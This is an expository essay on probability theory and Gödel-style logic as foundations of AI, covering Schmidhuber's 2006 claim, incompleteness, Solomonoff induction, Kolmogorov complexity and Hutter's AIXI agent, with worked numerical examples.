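# Probability theory and Gödel-style logic as foundations for a formal science of artificial intelligence

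## The claim that AI can become a formal science, and the two kinds of theory it joins

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that predict, solve problems and act toward goals. Most of its methods are heuristics, which people adopt because they work in practice, without proof that they are correct or optimal. A smaller line of research, dating to the 1960s, tries to define a general learning agent mathematically and prove how well it must perform. This research draws on probability theory and on mathematical logic in the tradition of Kurt Gödel, including the theory of what programs can compute. Its best-known products are Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that gives weight to every computable hypothesis; AIXI, an agent that plans with those predictions; and the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving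 that the change will help.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) made the boldest claim for this research in *2006*, an invited essay for the proceedings of a summit held in July 2006 at Monte Verità in Ascona, Switzerland. The summit marked fifty years of AI, counted from 1956, when John McCarthy coined the name. Schmidhuber argued that the field was older than its name and had already existed for 75 years, because Gödel's 1931 paper had founded the theory of computation and its limits. Besides making some forecasts for 2031, the essay claims that AI theory was then turning into a formal science, with proofs of optimality for agents in unknown environments, and that those proofs came from combining Gödel's kind of theory with probability.

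It is less clear how far the turn had gone, because Schmidhuber described it inconsistently. In the abstract Schmidhuber wrote that AI theory "has finally become a full-fledged formal science", but in the body only that a transition was beginning. Schmidhuber's companion paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, repeats the stronger claim. Four years later, *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous* (Schmidhuber, 2010) again described a process under way. Schmidhuber also admitted to bias, with reason, since the Gödel machine is Schmidhuber's own design and Marcus Hutter developed AIXI on a research grant that Schmidhuber held.

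According to Schmidhuber, many theoretical computer scientists used to look down on AI for its shortage of hard results, and Niklaus Wirth, who created the programming language Pascal, linked it to astrology.

### What Gödel and Turing supplied

A formal system is a fixed language with axioms and rules of inference, all so exact that a program can check every proof. The program tests whether each line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules.

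A program that can check proofs can also be used to list the statements they prove. Every proof is a finite string of symbols, so the crudest form of proof search runs through all strings in order of length, discards those that fail the check, and prints the last line of each one that passes. Given enough time, every provable statement appears in the list.

Listing a system's theorems, however, is weaker than deciding whether a given statement is a theorem. A statement that has not appeared after a billion steps may appear later or never. In *Gödel's Proof*, the philosopher Peter Suber warns against confusing a mechanical test for proofs, which every well-made system has, with a mechanical test for theorems, which strong systems usually lack. Most of Gödel's first result follows from this difference. If a consistent system could prove or refute every statement in its language, a program could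 decide whether any statement was a theorem by listing theorems until the statement or its negation appeared. So a consistent system with no mechanical test for theorems must have some statements it can neither prove nor refute.

Gödel's own route was more explicit. He assigned a whole number to each symbol, then to each statement, then to each proof. "This string is a proof of that statement" thereby becomes a relation between two numbers, and a system that can do a modest amount of arithmetic can express the relation and verify particular cases of it. Next comes self-reference. For any property of code numbers that the language can express, there is a mechanical recipe for a sentence D that the system proves equivalent to "the sentence with D's code number has this property". Choose the property of having no proof in the system F, and the recipe yields a sentence G for which

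$$F \vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Prov}_F(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$$

Here ⊢ means "proves", and the corner marks stand for the code number of G. If F proved G, that proof could be verified within F, so F would also prove that G is provable. By the equivalence, F would then prove not-G as well, making it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. Under an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, it cannot prove not-G either. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a variant sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

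According to the first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some statements in its own language. According to the second, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. This is because F can carry out the first half of the argument above about itself, and so proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

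Unprovability in Gödel's theorems is always relative to a particular system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. A statement that is unprovable in one system becomes provable if it is added as an axiom, but the new system has unprovable statements of its own. People often read more into the theorems than Gödel proved. Schmidhuber's summary, which leaves out this relativity, is that traditional mathematics is either flawed in a certain sense or contains true statements that are unprovable. The theorems also don't apply to some non-trivial theories, including the arithmetic of addition without multiplication and the elementary theory of the real numbers. Because provability depends on the system, what a machine that acts on proofs can establish depends on the axioms its designers put in.

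Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, dealt with much of the same subject in a form that is easier to work with. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step the current state and the symbol on the scanned square determine what the machine prints or erases, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. A number, such as π or e, is computable if some such machine can write out any number of its digits. Turing also defined a number that no such machine can compute.

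Turing's first example machine has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. Turing then showed how to encode any machine's table of instructions as a single integer. For this machine, the integer has 47 digits and begins 3133253117. Those ten digits encode the first instruction: in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2. A machine encoded this way can be the input to another machine. The universal Turing machine, given any machine's description on its tape, computes the same sequence as that machine. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, if one ignores their finite memory.

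With a universal machine, a theory of learning can define "every computable hypothesis" precisely as the set of programs for that machine, and a program can list them all. The theory is then also subject to the limits of computation. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, from a machine's number, whether the machine will keep printing digits forever.

### What probability supplies

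Probability theory covers the cases in which evidence falls short of proof. It begins with a prior, an assignment of weights to the hypotheses before the data come in. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of a hypothesis H after data D:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

This means multiplying each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it gave to the data, then rescaling the weights so that they again sum to one.

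A source of bits could be either Turing's first machine, with a prior weight of 0.1, or a fair coin, with a prior weight of 0.9. The source then produces 01010. The machine was certain to produce these bits, while the coin had one chance in 32. Multiplying each prior weight by the probability of the bits gives 0.1 for the machine and about 0.028 for the coin, so after rescaling the machine has a weight of about 0.78. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.5, or about 0.89. This prediction is a weighted average over both hypotheses, so it doesn't require settling which one is true.

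The result depends heavily on the prior. If the machine starts with a probability of 0.001, the same five bits raise it only to about 0.03, and if it starts with zero, no evidence will ever raise it. Schmidhuber put prediction in general into this form, with the probability that data x will continue with y proportional to the prior probability of the whole string xy, so the open question is which prior to use.

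An agent that acts also needs expected value, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Consider a bet that costs 8 dollars and pays 10 if the sixth bit is a 1. After the five bits above, it has an expected gain of about 90 cents. Before any bits arrived, the same bet had an expected loss of 2.50. The agents in Schmidhuber's essay face this kind of choice over a whole lifetime. At each time t the goal is to maximize

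$$u(t) = E_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; h(\le t)\right]$$

where r(τ) is the reward at time τ, T is the end of the agent's life, h(≤ t) is the history so far of inputs, actions and rewards, and μ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment responds. The difficulty is that the agent does not have μ and has to learn about it from a single life, with no repeat trials.

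### Deduction and induction

Deduction derives consequences from known facts, and its conclusions are certain if those facts are true. Induction forms hypotheses from experience, and the next observation may overturn them. Early AI put most of its effort into deduction. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a certain strategy would achieve its goal. Rule-based expert systems and logic programming, which dominated practical AI in the following years, also derived new facts from known ones. Ray Solomonoff was developing a general theory of induction over the same period, but mainstream AI researchers took little notice.

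The two stayed apart for so long partly out of habit and partly for computational reasons. By Schmidhuber's account, most AI researchers ignored theoretical computer science, and those who did look at the theory of induction found that its methods were incomputable in their most general form. They turned to techniques that had weaker foundations but would at least run. Schmidhuber is an advocate for the neglected theory, but his point about computability is hard to dispute.

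The tools also fitted together badly. Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that "classical" AI, which rested largely on first-order logic (the standard formal language for describing objects, their properties and relations), needed a way to handle uncertainty and learn from real data. He wrote that "modern" AI, which rests largely on probability, needed formal languages expressive enough for complex domains and prior knowledge.

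Mainstream AI adopted probability in the 1980s and 1990s through Bayes networks, hidden Markov models and similar techniques, which found uses from medical diagnosis to machine translation. Schmidhuber's essay treats this as a development in practical AI, whereas the new results in the 2006 claim were supposed to come from joining probability to the theory of proof and computation.

### Four ways of joining logic to probability

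The phrase "theory à la Gödel and probability theory" covers ways of combining logic and probability that have little in common. Logic can provide a theory of what is computable, proofs about programs, proofs about the machine itself, or the statements to which probabilities are assigned.

Solomonoff induction and AIXI take only computability theory from logic. The theory of universal machines supplies the list of hypotheses and a measure of each one's simplicity, the length of its program. The rest is probability. Bayes' rule reweights the hypotheses as observations come in, and AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines AIXI as Solomonoff's theory of induction combined with Bayesian reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). AIXI never derives a theorem from axioms. People often miss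 this, perhaps because Hutter proved theorems about AIXI and because a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, does use proofs.

Hutter search, an algorithm for any well-defined problem, uses proofs about programs. It spends part of its time searching within a formal system for proofs that some program solves the problem correctly and within a stated time, and it concentrates the rest on the programs with the best proven time bounds. It uses hardly any probability, since a well-defined problem leaves nothing about the world to guess. AIXI*tl* combines the two theories again. It chooses among programs of limited length and running time, and it admits only those whose estimates of their own expected reward it has proved sound.

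The Gödel machine examines its own program. As Schmidhuber describes it, the initial software contains axioms for arithmetic and probability theory, a description of the hardware, a formal utility function, and a description of that same software. A proof searcher works through these axioms. When it finds a proof that a rewrite would raise expected utility, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The statement to be proved involves probability because it concerns expected utility, but the machine rewrites itself only after proving that statement deductively. The incompleteness theorems imply that such a machine cannot prove its own axioms consistent, and a related result, Löb's theorem, restricts what it can conclude from the mere fact that a statement is provable.

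The remaining arrangement assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. For example, the axioms of arithmetic determine whether the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7, so with unlimited computing time the probability would be 0 or 1. For anyone who has not done the computation, one in ten seems about right. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because its axioms already require every provable statement to have probability 1. Schmidhuber's essay does not discuss logical uncertainty. Logical induction, a method from 2016, assigns probabilities of this kind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists it with the Gödel machine among the frameworks that researchers developed in response to AIXI's limitations.

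### What would count as a formal science

A formal science of AI in Schmidhuber's sense requires theorems about machines, not machines that reason formally. AIXI, its main example, does not itself prove theorems. Schmidhuber distinguished two convincing ways of doing AI research. One is to build something, by whatever means, that solves an interesting unsolved problem, such as beating the best human player of Go. The other is to prove that a new algorithm is optimal for an important class of AI problems. The field becomes formal as the second kind of work gains importance, which Schmidhuber expected to happen because he thought theorems outlast heuristics.

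A theorem of that kind requires an exact definition of the task, a named class of environments, a specified algorithm, and a stated sense of "optimal" in which nothing else does better. The definition of intelligence also has to change. Turing's test relies on a human judge, whereas Schmidhuber proposed to define intelligence by the abilities of universal optimal problem solvers, which would then be the standard for measuring practical systems. The model for formalizing AI was probability theory, which mathematicians used for centuries before Andrei Kolmogorov gave it axioms in 1933, and whose old optimal techniques are still used daily.

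Practicality is deliberately not among these requirements. Schmidhuber conceded in 2006 that AIXI is incomputable, that Hutter search may carry an enormous fixed overhead in computing time, that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine, and that heuristics would remain important. Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter, still defend the theory along these lines. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine, and grant that modern AI developments are "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". A critic could accept every theorem and still argue that a foundation for AI should contribute more to the field's development.

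## Solomonoff induction: prediction by weighing every program

In 1960, Ray Solomonoff, who had studied under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap at the University of Chicago, proposed a general prior. Every program counts as a hypothesis, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The task is always to predict the next symbol of a sequence. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argues that every problem of induction fits this form, including weather forecasting and classification.

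### Program length as a measure of simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal Turing machine (UTM) U print x:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p. A string of a million ones is simple in this sense, because a program for it needs only a short loop and about 30 bits to specify the number one million. Most strings of a million coin flips have no such short program. A program that copies one out needs about 40 bits on top of the million, plus a constant, because it must also indicate where the string ends.

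The programs are self-delimiting, meaning the machine can detect the end of a program from the bits it has read. No valid program is then the beginning of another, so a tape of random bits starts with at most one valid program. A given program of length ℓ appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^−ℓ. These probabilities therefore sum to at most one over all valid programs, so they can serve as prior weights.

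The definition extends to hypotheses. If μ is a probability distribution over sequences, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities.

### Two definitions of the universal mixture

The universal mixture ξ is a weighted sum of what all the hypotheses predict:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x)$$

Here ν(x) is the probability, under hypothesis ν, that the sequence begins with x. The predicted probability that symbol b comes next after data x is ξ(xb)/ξ(x). Computing this ratio applies Bayes' rule to all the hypotheses at once.

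Ideally the sum would run over all computable probability distributions, but no program can list exactly those. A program that has produced sensible probabilities for a long time may stall at the next symbol, and no general procedure can detect this in advance. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, avoided the problem by admitting semimeasures, which need only satisfy

$$\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$$

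and assign at most 1 to the empty string. Any shortfall is the probability that the program never produces another symbol. A program can list all the semimeasures whose values some program can approach from below through ever better estimates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* fixes such a list and gives its i-th entry the weight 2^−K(i).

The other definition needs no list of hypotheses. Fill the input tape of a UTM with fair coin flips, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. As Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, write it,

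$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum covers every input p that makes the machine output x, cut off at the point where the last symbol of x appears. Some of these inputs are complete deterministic programs. Others consist of a program for a random process, followed by bits that the program uses as its source of chance. M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, so theorems about one carry over to the other with slightly different constants.

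Solomonoff disliked the missing probability and always rescaled his predictions so that the chances of 0 and 1 added up to one. He had a long technical argument about this with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay, because after rescaling, a program can no longer approach the values from below. The choice matters little for prediction. In a 2008 paper, summarized in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he proved that for data from a distribution of complexity k, the expected total of the missing probability over the whole infinite sequence is at most k ln 2.

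### From the 1964 paper to the 1978 theorem

Solomonoff's 1960 report gave a string the probability 2^−n if its shortest description had n bits. There are 2^n binary descriptions of length n, so each length contributes a total weight of 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff fixed this with an extra factor that shrank with length. The report also suggested that if a string has several descriptions, each should count.

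Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed four models of induction, one of them a Bayesian scheme with priors based on the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine (UTM). He acknowledged in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes another of the four as a mixture over all computable distributions and adds that Solomonoff had already noted that no program can compute it. In Part II, Solomonoff applied the models to a few cases. For a coin of unknown bias, the method reproduced Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating a probability from past successes.

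Levin showed that M(x) is at least C·P(x) for every computable distribution P, where the constant C doesn't depend on x. In 1978 Solomonoff used this to prove that the expected total squared error of the predictions, over an infinite sequence, is at most −½ ln C. The formal science that Schmidhuber described already had this central theorem about prediction 28 years before the 2006 essay.

### A worked example with three hypotheses

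Suppose there are only three hypotheses, with program lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and the data are 010101.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of 010101 | Weight after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 2^−2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 2^−3 | 2^−6 | 2^−9 |
| Repeat 01 | 2^−5 | 1 | 2^−5 |

The prior weights add up to only 13/32, which is harmless because prediction depends on their ratios. After the first 0, "all zeros" is well ahead, and the mixture gives another 0 a probability of 9/11, or about 0.82. The next symbol is a 1. That refutes "all zeros" and leaves the other two exactly level, at 2^−5 each. From then on every symbol halves the weight of the coin and costs "repeat 01" nothing. After six symbols "repeat 01" leads by 16 to 1, and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is

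$$\frac{16}{17}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{17}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{33}{34} \approx 0.97$$

The full mixture would also include hypotheses such as "010101, then ones forever". These fit the data just as well, but they usually get less weight because their programs are longer.

### Why the predictions converge

Let μ be the distribution that actually produces the data, and suppose it is one of the hypotheses. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them belongs to μ, so

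$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$$

for every string x. This property is called dominance, and everything else follows from it.

Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu)$$

A prediction's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so log losses add, and taking minus the logarithm of both sides of the inequality gives a bound on total loss. The mixture never loses more than K(μ) bits beyond what μ loses, however long the sequence runs. In the example, the mixture's total loss on 010101 is 4.91 bits, just under the 5 bits of "repeat 01". Sterkenburg stresses that this bound holds on every individual sequence and against every predictor in the class, whether or not that predictor is the true one.

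Now average the extra loss over the sequences that μ produces. The average splits into one contribution for each time step, and none of them is negative. For binary symbols, each is at least twice the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true one, if one measures loss in natural logarithms. K(μ) bits equal K(μ) ln 2 in those units, and halving gives the bound that Hutter states, up to an additive constant:

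$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$$

where x with the subscript <t stands for the symbols before time t. An infinite sum of squares can stay finite only if the squares shrink to zero, so with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones.

For a hypothesis of weight 2^−5, the bound is about 1.73. The expected number of times the mixture's probability is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most 173 over an infinite future. The theorem doesn't determine when these errors occur.

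A similar calculation limits the number of mistakes. If the sequence is deterministic and the predictor always names the likelier symbol, each mistake means that the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to the total loss. If that loss is at most 5 bits, there can be at most 5 mistakes, and in the example there is one. For noisy sequences, Hutter's bound on the mixture's extra mistakes grows with the square root of the number made by an ideal predictor, which knows the true process exactly. If that process has a complexity of 100 bits and the ideal predictor makes 10,000 mistakes, the mixture makes at most about 1,800 more. Similar bounds hold for other loss functions, as long as the predictor's choices don't affect what comes next.

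The class of computable processes is very wide. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the bits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The mixture's predictions approach certainty on the even-numbered bits and a probability of one half on the odd-numbered bits.

The derivation works for any positive weights w, with log₂(1/w) in place of K(μ), so the theorem alone does not justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, argues that the weights 2^−K are still the best choice. If a program can compute another weighting w, one can describe any hypothesis by giving that program and then a code based on w, so K exceeds log₂(1/w) by at most the program's length plus a constant. Switching to w can therefore improve the bound for any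 hypothesis by no more than roughly the length of that program. This is a good argument for 2^−K as an all-purpose prior, though it already uses program length to measure the rival weightings.

### Predicting only some of the symbols

The bound depends on the complexity of the whole process, including parts that nobody wants to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over film files is very complex, and the bound in the standard theorem includes the complexity of both.

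In some sequences, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had argued that the prediction error on the repeated bits goes to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the sum of those errors can still be infinite, though it diverges very slowly and only when the odd bits follow an incomputable sequence. If each error is raised to a fixed power greater than 1, such as by squaring it, the sum is always finite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound for general patterns grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program.

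M does better at classification. If a program of k bits computes the correct labels within a fixed computable time limit, then the sum of the label errors, each raised to a fixed power greater than 1, is at most polynomial in k, whatever the inputs are. For squared errors, the bound grows roughly as k³. The mixture therefore learns a simple rule even amid complex data, though the guarantee is weaker than for whole sequences. A variant of M takes the symbols it need not predict as given instead of assigning them probabilities, which keeps even the plain sum of errors finite. Hutter's theory of agents uses this variant.

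### The choice of universal machine

K(x) depends on the UTM. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff found first and Kolmogorov rediscovered independently, limits how much. If U and V are both universal, some program makes U simulate V. Putting that program in front of any program for V gives a program for U, so

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

where c is the length of the simulator and does not depend on x. In the same way, M on one machine is at least 2^−c times M on the other.

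But c can be far larger than the data. If the simulator takes 2,000 bits, the theorem puts no useful limit on how much two machines can differ on a 100-bit string. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, Grace Solomonoff (2026) quotes her husband's early observation that, with a suitable definition, one can pack any string of data into a single bit.

Adding "010101, then ones forever" to the example as a 1-bit program shows the effect. The program fits the data perfectly, so it keeps its weight of 2^−1. The probability that the next symbol is 0 then falls from 0.97 to about 0.06, even though the six observed symbols are the same.

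The usual reply is that c stays fixed while the data grow. If the next symbol is 0, the intruder drops out at once, and the mixture's total loss is still below the 5 bits allowed by "repeat 01". This defence is sound for long sequences from a computable source, but less useful to someone with little data. It is also incomplete in the limit, because, as Sterkenburg notes, for any two universal mixtures of Levin's kind there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. A computable source, however, produces such a sequence with probability zero.

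A different reply is to treat the choice of machine as a way to express prior knowledge. Solomonoff took this view later in life, writing in 2003 that good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each problem domain. This view gives up the hope of a prior free of subjective choices, which was much of the method's appeal. Also, an agent that acts on its predictions may be unable to recover from a bad choice of machine, even though a system that only predicts can.

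It is tempting to remove the choice by averaging over all universal machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies this average, for a different purpose. Ordinary Solomonoff induction continues one sequence. A training set consists of many separate sequences, and if one joins them end to end, the order in which they stand may convey information that was not in the data. Young's method begins with a "hyperprior" H, which gives a weight to every UTM. After each training sequence it multiplies a machine's weight by the probability which that machine gave to the sequence, so the order makes no difference. If a machine U_μ generates the data, the method's total extra log loss on the dataset is below

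$$-\log_2 H(U_\mu)$$

however many sequences there are, and the average extra loss per sequence goes to zero.

Young also proved that every such average is the Solomonoff prior of a single UTM, and that every Solomonoff prior is such an average. Training on a dataset therefore amounts to switching from one universal machine to another that suits the data better, which gives a principled way to learn which machine to use. But Young acknowledges that the choice of initial hyperprior is as arbitrary as the choice of machine it replaces.

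### A predictor that no program can compute

One can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ whenever a program of length ℓ produces an output that begins with x. The estimate never falls, and it converges to M(x). But one can never tell how far it is from M(x), because a short program that has printed nothing so far may still print x. A prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, so its estimates can rise or fall.

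A cleverer construction could not avoid this incomputability, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 in a critique of Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg presents a short version of the argument. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol at each step, then choosing a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol, while a program that simulates it could predict the sequence perfectly. Every computable predictor therefore fails completely on some computable sequence, so a method that succeeds on all computable sequences must be incomputable.

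Solomonoff's reply was "Incomputability — it's not a bug, it's a feature!", as Grace Solomonoff reports. Any computable method will never consider some regularities, even in infinite time, so a method that considers all of them must be incomputable. Putnam's argument supports this, but it also implies that every approximation anyone can run misses some regularities, so the convergence theorem does not carry over to the approximation. According to Young, an earlier study by Sterkenburg concluded that no computable approximation keeps any of the method's optimality properties. Researchers who now describe language models as approximate universal predictors therefore need evidence other than the theorem to support the comparison.

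One can also change the prior. Schmidhuber's 2002 Speed Prior penalizes programs for long running times as well as for length, which makes it quick to approximate. Hutter noted that it was unclear which distributions the Speed Prior dominates, and the kind of convergence proof given above requires dominance.

### Processes outside the class

The convergence theorem assumes that the true process is computable. Sterkenburg considers this a substantive assumption about the world, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

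Hutter replies that all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision, so the assumption is very weak. He also shows that if the true process is not computable but some computable distribution stays within a fixed total divergence c of it, the error bound rises by only c.

Some ordinary processes are not near misses in this sense. For example, almost every possible bias of a coin is an incomputable number, and the divergence from a coin with any fixed computable bias keeps growing as the flips accumulate. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, show that the mixture still predicts such processes well. They construct a single program that picks the parameters of a statistical model at random, with precision that increases as the sequence grows. For every sequence, the probability that this program produces it is within a factor of about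 5 of the probability that the Bayesian model with continuous parameters assigns. The mixture contains this program, so its total log loss exceeds the model's by at most a constant. For a coin whose bias lies between 0.1 and 0.9, this implies an extra loss of at most about ½ log₂ n bits after n flips, plus a constant. For a million flips, the extra loss is roughly 10 bits before adding the constant.

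We can also defend the method without assuming anything about nature. The log-loss bound holds on every sequence, against every computable predictor. If people can only use computable methods, the mixture does nearly as well as any method available to them, whenever some method succeeds. I would call this the best reply if people could use the mixture, but it isn't computable. Gács and Vitányi, who admire the theory, accept as justified the criticism that the formula belongs to a different category from the sources it predicts.

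### Minimum description length and Bayesian model averaging

Minimum description length (MDL) is a practical method that Jorma Rissanen developed from Solomonoff's ideas. In its simplest form, it selects the single hypothesis with the smallest total of its own length and the length of the data encoded using it. In the example, the total is 5 bits for "repeat 01" and 3 + 6 = 9 bits for the coin. MDL therefore selects "repeat 01" and predicts a 0 with certainty, while the mixture assigns it a probability of 0.97. If the next bit is 1, the log loss is infinite for the selected hypothesis and about 5 bits for the mixture.

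For long data the two are usually closer than this suggests. Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Gács and Vitányi give the relation

$$Km(x) - 2\log Km(x) \le -\log M(x) \le Km(x)$$

So if the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, including all the other explanations shortens the description by at most about 20 bits. In practice, people also restrict MDL to a class of models that a computer can search, which makes it usable.

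Bayesian model averaging keeps all the hypotheses and weights them, as Solomonoff's mixture does. The three-hypothesis example is a case of it, and the proof of convergence works for any countable class. But an ordinary statistician chooses the class, either a few models or a family with adjustable parameters, and the guarantees hold only if the truth is in or near that selection. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's version as a general account of inductive reasoning because it dispenses with that selection. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, similarly claims that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior with almost the same predictions. The replacement loses at most a constant number of bits, roughly the length of a program for the statistician's model. Unlike the universal mixture, however,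 the statistician's average can usually be computed.

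## AIXI: Hutter's universal agent

AIXI is Hutter's extension of Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't affect the sequence it observes, but an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so the agent has to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. The name is "AI" followed by xi, the Greek letter ξ that stands for the universal mixture.

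The agent and the environment take turns. In cycle k, the agent takes an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. The interaction lasts m cycles, and the agent's goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards.

### From a known world to an unknown one

Hutter builds the agent in three steps, starting with an environment that is a known deterministic program. Each policy then leads to a single history with a single total reward. If the numbers of actions, observations and cycles are finite, there are finitely many policies, and a computer can simulate them all and pick the one with the highest total reward. Hutter considers this unremarkable because assuming a completely known environment has "trivialized everything".

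Next, a known probability distribution μ replaces the program. It can describe chance in the environment itself, uncertainty about which deterministic environment is the real one, or both. The best policy is now the one with the highest expected total reward, and Hutter calls the agent that follows it AIμ. If h is the history so far, its action in cycle k is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\;\mu(o_k r_k\dots o_m r_m \mid h,\,a_k\dots a_m)$$

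The last factor is the probability of one possible future, given the history and a choice of actions, and the bracket is the total reward in that future. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. This kind of search, called expectimax, resembles the search in a chess program, with averages over chance in place of the opponent's best replies.

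The bracketed sum has to include the rewards from the agent's whole remaining life. Hutter's example is a series of chess games in which the only reward is 1 for each win. An agent that maximized only the next reward would play very badly, since most moves bring no reward. Hutter claims no originality for AIμ, which restates the sequential decision theory that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s.

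The last step deals with an unknown μ by putting the universal mixture ξ in its place. Every program that reads actions and returns observations and rewards now counts as a possible environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the resulting agent in one line. If e_i stands for the observation and reward of cycle i together, and the subscript 1:m means cycles 1 to m, the formula is

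$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula can be read from right to left. For each possible future, combined with the past, AIXI finds every program q that makes the universal machine U output exactly those observations and rewards when given the actions a_1 to a_m. It adds up the weights 2^−ℓ(q) of these programs and multiplies the sum by the total reward from now to the end of life. It then averages and maximizes in turn, back to the present cycle. The "arg max" at the front selects the best action. AIXI takes that action, receives the environment's response, and repeats the whole calculation.

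AIXI learns only through the last sum. The condition under the summation sign excludes any program that would have produced a different past. The sum covers only deterministic programs, but it still accounts for noisy environments, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones. The formula doesn't rescale the remaining programs' weights to add up to one, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which action is best.

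### A two-step example

AIXI will sometimes give up reward to find something out, even though its formula contains no special term for curiosity. Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B always gives 1 in one possible world, with weight 0.4, and always gives 0 in the other, with weight 0.6.

With one pull left, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4, so the agent pulls A. With two pulls left, starting with A is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, because the agent learns nothing about B and pulls A again. Starting with B reveals which world is the real one. If B pays, the agent pulls it again and collects 2 in total. If it doesn't, the agent switches to A and collects 0.5. The expected total is

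$$0.4\times 2 + 0.6\times 0.5 = 1.1$$

so the agent tries B first, even though B is the worse choice for a single pull.

Alternating sums and maxima lets the second choice depend on the first result, which is the only reason B is worth trying first. An agent that had to fix both pulls in advance would expect 0.8 from pulling B twice and 0.9 from pulling each once, so it would pull A twice.

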